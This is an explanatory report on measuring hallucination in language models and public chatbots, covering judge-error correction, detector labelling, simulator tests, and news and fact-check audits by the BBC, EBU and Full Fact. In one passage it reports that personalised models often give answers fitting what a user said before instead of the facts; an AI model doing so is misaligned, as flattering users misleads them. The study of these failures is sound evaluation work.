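Errors in reference answers matter more as models improve. If 2.8% of the reference answers in a round of HalluLens are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will still be marked wrong on 2.8% of them. That hardly affects a comparison with GPT-4o, which was wrong on 43%, but it could account for most of the measured errors of a model that seldom makes any. Users of a fixed list can find and correct its errors over several years, as Haas and colleagues did for SimpleQA. A generator that writes a new list each time loses those corrections and introduces new errors. *DeepFact* instead keeps the same benchmark and repeatedly audits its reference answers. That would fix TruthfulQA's answer on cannabis, but the questions could still leak.

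Changes in difficulty are easier to control, but a generator has to control more than the choice of pages. In SSP-Bench, models failed on an average of 31.7% of questions with numerical answers but fewer than 9% of those about years, decades or historical periods, so a round that happened to contain more statistics would make every model look worse. *IRB* (2026), which also generates factual questions on demand, uses a knowledge graph, a structured network of facts, to control more tightly what the language model writes. The two large versions of SSP-Bench's hallucination test had average failure rates of 26.1% and 26.2%, so a generator can keep difficulty steady even when the models guiding it change. Deniz and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends mainly on how obscure the source facts are.

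Changing the questions makes it harder to compare scores over time. If a model scored 70% last year and its successor scores 74% on this year's questions, the tester has to run the old model on the new questions to know how much of the gain is real. This is impossible once the developer has withdrawn the old model. One compromise is to keep some questions from each round secret and reuse them in the next, which links the two sets of scores while limiting what can leak. But a company that receives the secret questions through its own service could still record them.

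A recently written question may not be new to a model. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) compares an established fact-checking benchmark with claims that fact-checkers reviewed in the last quarter of 2025. Six language models wrote fact-checking articles about the claims, and the researchers measured how closely the evidence in these articles matched the evidence in the human-written originals. The match was weaker on the recent claims for all six models, which is consistent with less memorisation. But a significant minority of the recent claims still showed signs of contamination. False claims often circulate for years before someone checks them again, so the answer to a new question may already be in a model's training data.

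## How far can the judge of live answers be trusted?

Even when no model has seen the questions, a live score reflects both the model's mistakes and the judge's, and the judge's make up a larger share of the total when the model makes few mistakes.

### How judge errors enter the score

Two numbers describe a judge that marks each answer true or false. Sensitivity is the share of false answers that it marks false, and specificity is the share of true answers that it marks true. If a model's real error rate is *p*, the judge will report:

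observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The reported error rate includes both the false answers that the judge catches and the true answers that it wrongly marks false. If the judge is right 95% of the time on both true and false answers, a model that is wrong on 5% of questions gets a reported rate of 9.5%, with 4.75% from each group. For a model that is wrong on 40% of questions, the two groups make up 38% and 3%, so the reported rate is 41%.

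| Real error rate | Reported error rate | Share of "false" verdicts that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 40% | 41% | 7% |

When a model's answers are mostly true, the judge wrongly rejects more true answers than it wrongly accepts false ones, so it reports too many errors. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when half the answers are false, and above that level this judge reports too few errors. It also understates improvement. If a developer halves a model's real error rate from 4% to 2%, the reported rate falls only from 8.6% to 6.8%.

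### Correcting for the judge

A tester who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can work backwards. Collecting the terms in *p* gives:

observed rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and therefore:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the reported rate of 9.5%, the formula gives (0.095 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.045 / 0.90 = 5%, which is the real rate. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

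*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this method to language models' accuracy. People and the judge label the same sample of answers, called a calibration set, and the tester uses these labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The corrected score then needs a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the test questions and the calibration set. The paper notes that most evaluations with model judges report a single figure with no interval.

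The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a judge is as likely to mark a true answer as false as it is to mark a false answer as false, so its verdicts don't help distinguish the two. When the sum is only slightly above 1, the formula magnifies small errors in the other numbers.

Even with a good judge, a small calibration set leaves the corrected error rate uncertain. If people label 200 true answers and the judge gets 95% of them right, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 98%. With an observed rate of 9.5%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from 1.7% to 8.1%. Sensitivity matters much less here, since moving it from 90% to 100% changes the corrected rate only from 5.3% to 4.7%. A calibration set for a strong model therefore needs many true answers as well as errors. The formula can even give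 a negative rate. If the same judge marks only 4% of a model's answers false, the result is −1.1%, from which the tester can conclude only that the error rate is low.

The judge may also assess one model more accurately than another. Suppose two models are both wrong on 5% of questions, but the second writes longer answers and the judge's specificity on them is only 93%. The observed error rates are 9.5% and 11.4%. A tester who corrects both with the first model's calibration gets 5.0% and 7.1%, even though the true rates are equal. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration set between models by default. It recommends reporting how much the judge's quality differs between the models, with a confidence interval. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the worse one appear better.

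### People and word-matching rules

Sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with people, who also make mistakes. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three volunteers recruited from the researchers' friends and acquaintances each labelled 200 answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.799 out of a possible 1. That is good, but the human labels are still uncertain for some answers. Legal or medical answers need labellers with specialist knowledge, which makes a large calibration set expensive.

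Word-overlap rules are the alternative that needs the least computation. ROUGE-L, originally a measure for grading summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text separately, then takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Studies of hallucination detectors have often counted an answer as false if it scores below 0.3.

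Suppose the reference answer to the Olympics question is "Paris". Only one of the ten words in the reply "The latest Summer Olympics took place in Paris in 2024" matches, so the reply scores 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or 0.18, and the rule marks it false. Every reply of six or more words fails against a one-word reference. The rule can also pass a wrong answer. If the reference is "in Paris in 2024", the reply "in Tokyo in 2021" matches two of its four words and scores 0.5.

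The volunteers' labels show how much the choice of judge matters. The counts below are calculated from the precision, recall and agreement figures that Janiak and colleagues report.

| Judge | Wrong answers marked false | Right answers marked false | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 96% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini, given the reference answer | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 96% | 82% |

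Both judges caught nearly all the errors, but ROUGE-L also rejected most of the correct answers. The researchers chose many of the answers because the two judges disagreed on them, so these figures do not estimate how well either judge would do on an ordinary set.

### What better labels did to the detectors

If a scoring rule marks long answers as wrong, a detector can score well by flagging them. Janiak and colleagues tested this by scoring six detectors twice on the same answers, first with labels from ROUGE-L and then from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the average AUROC over three question sets for four of the detectors.

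| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, model judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Some scores changed by about 10% or less, and a few rose. The largest fall was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one question set, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the new score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The order of the detectors also changed. On Llama, eRank was the best of the six with ROUGE-L labels but fourth with the model judge's labels.

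EigenScore and eRank, whose performance fell on both models, also correlate strongly with answer length (0.76 to 0.89). Length does not explain every case, since perplexity on Llama has a correlation of 0.84 with length and its performance did not fall. In a more direct test, Janiak and colleagues repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which did not make any answer more or less true. After four repetitions, the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels on one question set rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

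Length remained a strong baseline even with the model judge's labels. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, ahead of every detector except semantic entropy at 0.732. On Llama, variation in length scored 0.751, about the same as EigenScore's 0.747. Part of length's strong performance could still come from the labels, because GPT-4o-mini may also judge long answers more strictly.

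Example answers in the prompt also narrowed the gap between the two sets of labels, probably because they led the models to write in the short format of the reference answers. BERTScore, a newer similarity measure that compares word meanings as a language model represents them, agreed with the model judge less than ROUGE-L did.

### Model judges, with a reference answer and without

A model judge works best when it has a known right answer to compare against. In HalluLens's short-answer task, Llama-3.1-70B compares each reply with the reference answer. Bang and colleagues found that it correctly judged whether a reply was right 95.56% of the time, and whether the model had declined to answer 96.67% of the time.

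If the judge is equally accurate on true and false answers, correcting for its mistakes hardly changes GPT-4o's error rate per attempt, which falls from 45.2% to 44.7%. But a model with a reported rate of 5% would have a corrected rate of 0.6%, so nearly all of its reported errors would be true answers that the judge marked false.

A judge's accuracy alone doesn't show how far to trust it, because judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. Suppose two judges both score 95.5% on a calibration set with equal numbers of true and false answers. One accepts 99% of true answers (its specificity) and flags 92% of false ones (its sensitivity), while the other has these figures reversed. For a model that is wrong on 5% of questions, the first judge would report an error rate of about 5.6% and the second about 12.6%. HalluLens's rules may also push its judge towards a higher rate, because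 they count a verdict of "unverifiable" as a hallucination.

Judges that have to find their own evidence do much worse. For HalluLens's long answers, a program picks the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and Llama-3.1-405B decides whether they support it. Bang and colleagues checked 500 claims by hand and found that the final verdict matched the human one 76.8% of the time. For 15.4% of the claims, people found evidence in Wikipedia that the program had missed. Another 5% could not be settled from Wikipedia.

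Missing evidence did not always lead to a wrong verdict. The program found no useful passage for the claim that human hair is made of keratin, but the judge correctly accepted it, presumably from memory. However, a judge that relies on memory could also approve a misconception it shares with the model under test.

At this level of accuracy, judge errors distort every score, including those of weak models. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the judge is right 76.8% of the time on supported and unsupported claims alike. Correcting for its errors would then lower GPT-4o's rate of unsupported claims from 29% to about 11% and raise Mistral Nemo's from 62% to about 72%, widening the gap between them from 33 points to about 61. Min and colleagues' automatic FActScore nevertheless came within two points of the human scores. A total can be accurate despite many wrong verdicts if the judge happens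 to wrongly accept about as many claims as it wrongly rejects, but that balance may not hold for a new model.

### When two judges agree

Some testers check a judge against another judge, which costs much less than hiring people. Deniz and colleagues had two models, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 27B, grade all the factual answers in SSP-Bench. The two judges' scores for the 14 models in the main comparison correlated at 0.998, and both gave the same three models the highest scores. Across all models, the correlation was 0.909.

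The higher figure is weaker evidence of agreement between the judges than it seems. Thirteen of the 14 models scored between 85.6% and 92.9%, and Gemma 3 1B scored 46.4%. With one model so far below the rest, two judges would show a high correlation even if they disagreed about the order of the other 13.

Two judges can agree and both be wrong. If each is wrong on 5% of answers and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 90.5% of verdicts (0.95² + 0.05²). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every verdict and still be wrong on 5%. Shared mistakes are likely because language models learn from much of the same text. In SSP-Bench, the judges also worked from the same reference answers, so if a reference answer still gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, both judges will mark "Paris" false.

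Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, since it proves that at least one judge is wrong. In the safety part of SSP-Bench, where judges decide whether a reply to a harmful request is safe, two specialised judges ranked the models almost identically (Kendall's tau of 0.865), so a tester who wants only a ranking could use either. But one rated 75% of replies safe on average and the other 96%. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 14% and 75%. Deniz and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the more lenient judge's fixed policy, which has no category for harms such as harassment and manipulation.

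### The stored answers behind a live score

When judges disagree, only labels from outside the judges can show which one is right. A judge that decides whether an answer is false is a detector, and testers validate it on human-labelled answers, which form a small stored-answer benchmark. A live score from a model judge therefore depends on a stored-answer test and shares its weaknesses, including ageing. The judge's measured accuracy may not hold for a newer model, and testers need people to label some of that model's answers to check.

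The summarisation leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, relies on this arrangement at scale. The models under test write new summaries of a fixed set of articles, and a detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) checks each summary for consistency with its article. The judge doesn't have to search for evidence, since the article supplies all of it, but it must detect every unsupported detail.

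Vectara replaced the original articles because it considered them to have become too easy for current models. Bang and colleagues had already classed the old test as easy. Awadallah and Mendelevitch write in *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard* that the current version has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and mixes simple and complex texts. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the articles run from 50 to 24,000 words, the judge is now HHEM-2.3, and the latest update was in May 2026.

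Harder articles reduce the effect of judge error, because when good models make more mistakes, the judge's own errors account for less of the score. But the judge can more easily overlook support for a claim in a long article, which would lower its specificity. A model's old and new rates are not comparable, since the articles and the judging method both changed.

Vectara keeps the new articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also prevents outsiders from labelling a sample of the summaries to measure the judge's errors. Outsiders can download an open version of the judge, HHEM-2.1-Open, though DEV.co cautions that it may perform differently from HHEM-2.3.

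On FaithBench, the set of disputed summaries from the old leaderboard, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of 58%. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to 1.16, and the correction divides by that sum minus one, or 0.16. An error of one percentage point in the observed rate would become about six points in the corrected rate. Ordinary summaries are easier to judge, but as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors may resemble those in the disputed summaries.

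### Letting a simulator supply the truth

A tester can avoid a fallible judge by asking about a world whose state a program already knows. In *HalluWorld*, published in May 2026, Liu and colleagues build such tests in three settings:

- a gridworld, a simple game in which an agent moves between rooms that contain objects, doors, fire and water;
- chess, with positions taken from real puzzles and then played on for several random moves;
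- a computer terminal, with records of an AI agent's attempts at software tasks.

A chess question might be whether White can legally capture a certain pawn, and a chess program can check the answer. In one terminal record, a script saves a model's weights without training it, and the question is whether the weights reflect training on the data. The models answer in a fixed format, so a simple rule can score every reply. The table shows the share of wrong answers for four models.

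| Model | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 0.3% of the chess questions wrong, or about one in 348. With a judge that was right 95% of the time, the measured rate would have been more than 5%, so only exact scoring can measure a rate this low. The comparison between models is less exact because models with reasoning had up to 16,000 tokens for thinking, while the others had 256 tokens for their whole answer. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of the chess questions wrong.

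Researchers who control the world can also run cleaner experiments. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o the gridworld as a text map instead of a list of objects, its error rate doubled from 6.8% to 13.6%. In one level, an accurate notice board explaining the rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's error rate from 28.4% to 42.0%.

They also compared how accurately models answer questions during a task and about stored observations. The models received the same sequence of gridworld states in both conditions, but in one it was presented as a continuing conversation about moving through the rooms. GPT-5.5 got 27.4% of questions wrong in the conversation and 40.7% without it. Of 12 models, five did significantly better in the conversation and none did significantly worse. A different model had chosen all the moves, so the result does not show how the tested models would do on routes they chose themselves.

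Requiring an exactly known truth limits the test to a narrow kind of question. A model that predicts the wrong square for a flood has reasoned badly about a toy world, but it is unclear whether it would also invent a court case or a medical guideline. The fixed format prevents the model from volunteering the kind of false detail that models add to biographies, and leaves it little choice about how much to assert.

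The terminal records are closer to real work, but the simulator no longer determines every correct answer. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the records, and it also rated whether each question had a clear answer. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with the top rating, but the labels still depend on a model's judgement. GPT-5.5 and o3 both failed 23.1% of the questions designed to test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence, far more than in any other category. Some of those failures may be due to faulty labels, which people could look for by checking the questions that all the strongest models miss.

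## What does testing chatbots as the public uses them add?

A product audit tests a public chatbot with ordinary questions, though some answers will be hard to judge. A simulator like HalluWorld's gives exact scores, but on questions that few people would ever ask.

### Between the model and the user

Most of the live tests described so far use an application programming interface (API), the channel through which software developers access a model. The tester chooses a model, sends a prompt and gets an answer with little added, unless the test calls for tools such as search.

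A chatbot's website adds several layers between the user and the model. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) describes how the provider combines the user's prompt with its own hidden instructions and the conversation so far before sending anything to the model. The service may add memories that the user asked it to keep or that it inferred from earlier chats. It may also search the web, and it may send different users to different models without telling them. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, note that ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out users which model wrote a reply. ChatGPT named a model when they asked, but they could not verify the answer. Providers also make many updates without announcing them, so even a model with a fixed name can change, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out.

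Personalisation can change answers a great deal. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste set questions into their own accounts, and compared the replies with API answers from the same models. When asked to recommend companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of API answers but only 35% of answers from users' accounts. Replies to two medical questions with known answers also varied more in users' accounts, though the researchers had picked questions that the models already answered inconsistently. In a larger test, they added simulated chat histories to 514 general knowledge questions. GPT-4o mini then gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten ordinary runs for 23% of the questions. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised models often give answers that fit what a user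 has said before instead of the facts.

Auditors usually exclude this effect by starting a fresh chat for every question, often from a new account, so their results describe what a new user would see.

### Three thousand answers about the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries asked the same 30 questions in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Some broadcasters also added local questions.

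A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions and 353 to the local ones, without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion. An inaccuracy, for example, counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The table shows the proportion of answers to the shared questions that had significant problems. The last column is calculated from the study's published counts.

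| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, apart from quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy, even counting misquotations. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), which covers missing links and claims that the cited page does not support. Gemini looks by far the worst by the overall rate but the best on plain factual accuracy, so a test of truthfulness alone would have missed its main weakness. Readers need a supporting source to check an answer, and an API test without search tools would have had no sources to rate.

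Other audits also report totals that combine several kinds of failure. According to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, the startup Forum AI found in May 2026 that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, as judged by Forum AI's own model.

The BBC and EBU study also tested answers about current facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was the pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply.

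The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites also lifted those blocks during the test, so the assistants could use some articles that would usually be unavailable to them.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists rated answers to 100 news questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. EBU compares only the BBC's answers from the two rounds. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance in samples of this size.

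The two rounds also differed in ways that affect the comparison. The first used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, which probably made the second round harder. But the organisers had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. The improvement in the total is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

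The assistants also declined fewer questions, 0.5% of the full set compared with 3% in the first BBC round. Other audits recorded the same change. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, a test before the British election of July 2024, found that Gemini often refused to answer. In its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, prompts chatbots with known falsehoods and scores each reply as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as chatbots adopted web search. NewsGuard thought this was one reason false information had become more common in the replies.

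### Does an API test count as a product audit?

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began auditing chatbots in February 2026. Just before publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutrally worded question about the claim, and they asked again after publication. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. In one case, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real.

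The published list has 33 entries from before publication and six from after. An entry can cover several models, so the 33 earlier entries contain 60 wrong answers when each model is counted separately. Grok gave 23 of them. Full Fact does not report how many questions were asked, so these counts cannot be converted into error rates.

Full Fact tested the models through APIs, and both OpenAI and Google objected. OpenAI said this did not test the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT. It added that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, which mattered for interpreting the results. Google said the study had used out-of-date models through a developer channel that "isn't representative of how most people use AI", and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tested them there.

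Full Fact said it can't tell which version of a chatbot people are using in apps or online, so it sampled three named Gemini models (2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro) and used ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 without specifying a model.

Google's point about old models is only partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact describes as part of Google's latest generation, gave seven of the 28 wrong Gemini answers before publication. OpenAI's point about links may matter more, since about four in five entries on the list concern pictures or videos. Asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally, Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale, which suggests that neither model had access to the picture. But people paste links into chatbots too, and the models could truthfully have replied that they could not open the post.

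In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested whether APIs give a fair picture of chatbots in general. They sent identical questions to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and the website within seconds of each other. They used nine benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience, and asked every question five times by each route. The systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For GPT 5.4 the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 when both ran through the API.

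The order of the systems often changed as well. The average rank correlation between the two routes was 0.52. It was only 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where their scores were much further apart. An API test can therefore identify large differences in factual knowledge, but it does not reliably identify small ones.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues could not find the cause of the gap. When they added publicly circulated copies of the providers' hidden instructions to their API prompts, the average size of the difference fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The copies may have been incomplete or outdated, and the website may have been running a slightly different model.

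These results do not suggest that Full Fact's use of APIs exaggerated the errors, since the websites did worse on average. But Wang, Baumann and colleagues had switched off search in ChatGPT and Claude and told Gemini not to use it. Questions about a claim that appeared online yesterday depend on search, and APIs and websites differ much more when search is available. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues left it available and sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini three times by each route, with a typical delay of a fifth of a second. On average, only 12.0% of the websites shown as sources in either reply to a question appeared in both replies for ChatGPT, and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference is ordinary variation, because the same service can cite different pages when a user repeats a question. Different sources also needn't lead to different facts. Still, tests without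 search are not enough to dismiss either company's objection.

### When the fact check becomes the source

Full Fact's design has a second complication, which using the public websites would not have removed. After Full Fact published its articles on a fake picture of burning ambulances and a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins, Grok and one Gemini model corrected their earlier answers and cited those articles. The second round of questions therefore partly measured whether a chatbot could find a page that the testers had just published.

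Full Fact wanted to see how its work affects the answers people get, so this effect serves one of its aims. But the later answers are a misleading guide to how reliable a chatbot is, because they cover claims that have a professional fact check, and many false claims never get one. The effect resembles contamination, except that the answer reaches the model within days through search instead of through training.

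Giving models relevant evidence can greatly improve their fact-checking. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of relevant articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best set-up scored 0.90 with the summaries and 0.27 without them, on a measure that averages performance over the possible verdicts and has a maximum of 1.

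However, finding the right page doesn't guarantee a right answer. Two Gemini models continued to describe a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real after Full Fact debunked it. Grok withdrew a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then said he was not the mayor.

The same problem weakens Google's reply. Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, and by then the website's search tool could find the charity's fact checks. The retest shows that the website could debunk the claims at that point, but not how it would have answered a user before the fact checks were published. A fairer comparison would put new claims to the API and the website at the same time, before anyone had published a correction.

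Measuring how much a fact check changes the answers would also need a comparison group, because other news outlets may cover a claim in the same week and a chatbot might improve without help from Full Fact. Full Fact could choose some finished articles at random, delay them for a few days and ask the chatbots about all the claims on the same schedule. Delaying a correction to a harmful rumour could let it do more damage, so this would suit only minor claims.

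### The same questions every day

Full Fact's second study, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, appeared in October 2026 and concerns settled facts and civic questions more than viral rumours. Staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. TRT Haber, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the testing began in mid-July and covered five chatbots, namely ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. Asking each of the five every question once a day would produce about 7,700 answers.

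Full Fact's team annotated repeated answers by hand, using five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Its findings come from specific responses, so they are better evidence of what kinds of error occur than of how often. If the questions went through APIs, as in the first study, OpenAI's and Google's objections to using APIs would apply too.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. One of their most common weaknesses was presenting old information as current. TRT Haber reports that DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as a weekly payment to asylum seekers, although that rate had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. Several chatbots also presented rules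 for one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied to all of it.

Repeating questions daily exposed errors that a single test could have missed. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days, which is correct because the women's team won the European Championship that year. On other days they gave 2022, the year of the team's previous win. Asking once would have produced either a right or a wrong answer, with no sign that the chatbot's answers varied.

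One error came from arithmetic. On 4 August, Gemini gave a figure of 12,210 for the migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. Both figures were right, but the result included the people who arrived on 1 August. Checking the source figures alone would not have caught the error.

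Full Fact plans further reports over the next year, and it published the questions and its benchmark answers with this one. Outsiders can therefore check its judgements, but chatbots with a search tool can also find the answers. If later rounds use the same questions, chatbots could improve partly because of the report itself. Full Fact could detect this by adding unpublished questions on the same subjects and checking whether the answers to both sets improve equally.

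### Where did the error come from?

A wrong answer recorded in an audit could come from the model's memory, the search or the page that the search found. Saved links sometimes show which. When a BBC journalist asked about bird flu, Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. Without the link, the claim would have looked made up, but the article was presumably right when it was published, so the service had either picked the wrong page or failed to account for its date.

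*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* goes further by also testing models with search turned off. In February 2026, it tested six models on five-option questions about same-day BBC stories. The study calls them production systems but reached them through APIs, which made it possible to turn search off. On North American news, the models scored between 89% and 97% with search and between 51% and 61% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. A correct answer in an audit that always leaves search on therefore doesn't show that the search worked, because models can often infer a new development from what they learned in training. HalluHard made a similar comparison on harder questions and found that the gains from search varied by subject.

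The researchers also had three language models classify all 1,497 errors from the main test. In their classification, 38.8% of the errors came from failing to find relevant content, 32.7% from finding a page on the same topic with different details, and only 3.3% from misreading the right source. But all three classifiers agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. The researchers acknowledge that the categories do not fully separate the model's errors from the search engine's, since the model being tested helps write the search query and choose among the results.

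Some answers marked wrong may not be false. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A model that answered from an English source was marked wrong because the question came from the Hindi article. Every model scored lowest on Hindi questions. The average was 79%, compared with 89–91% for the other five languages, and such mismatches explain part of the gap.

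Companies also differ in their access to sources. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The BBC restricts AI companies' use of its site, so a company that respects the restrictions may have to rely on second-hand reports. A lower score could therefore reflect a company's legal caution, and a new licensing deal might change the score without any change to the model.

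A tester can narrow down the cause of an error by asking each question without search, with search, and with the correct article pasted into the prompt. If the model fails even with the article, the problem is reading or reasoning. If it succeeds only with the article, the search failed to find or select the right evidence. Some websites have no switch to turn search off, so Wang, Baumann and colleagues could only ask Gemini not to search. Even where the switch exists, outsiders can't see every page the service retrieved or know whether its hidden instructions have changed.

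Regulation may make some of this information available. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this designation brings independent audits and access to data for researchers. When a chatbot gets a question wrong, the most useful data would be which model answered, what instructions it had at the time and which pages it received.

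## Can a live result be repeated and compared?

A tester can score the same stored answers again, but more can change between runs of a live test. If a chatbot's error rate was 10% last month and is 13% now, the model may have got worse, the company may have replaced it, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Why a second run differs

Luck affects a model's score because the model normally picks each word at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed. Artificial Analysis sets the temperature at 0.6 for most reasoning models and asks each of the 3,000 questions in AA-Omniscience v1.1 once. A question that a model would get right half the time therefore counts as either right or wrong.

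Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable word, but the answers can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests arrive at once. When two words are almost equally probable, the model's choice can depend on that difference, and the rest of the answer may change too.

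Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked an open Qwen3 model to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Both are correct, so a change in wording can leave a judge's verdict unchanged. When they rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on traffic, all 1,000 replies matched, but customers of a commercial service can't make that change themselves.

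Changing the settings can matter far more. In HalluHard, temperature had little effect, but changing the reasoning effort moved GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions by about 21 points. "Maximum effort" is also an unreliable description, because the levels differ even within one family of models. A Google slide reproduced on software developer Willison's weblog lists the top level as "high" for Gemini 4 Carbon and "xhigh" for Gemini 4 Neon.

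### When the model changes

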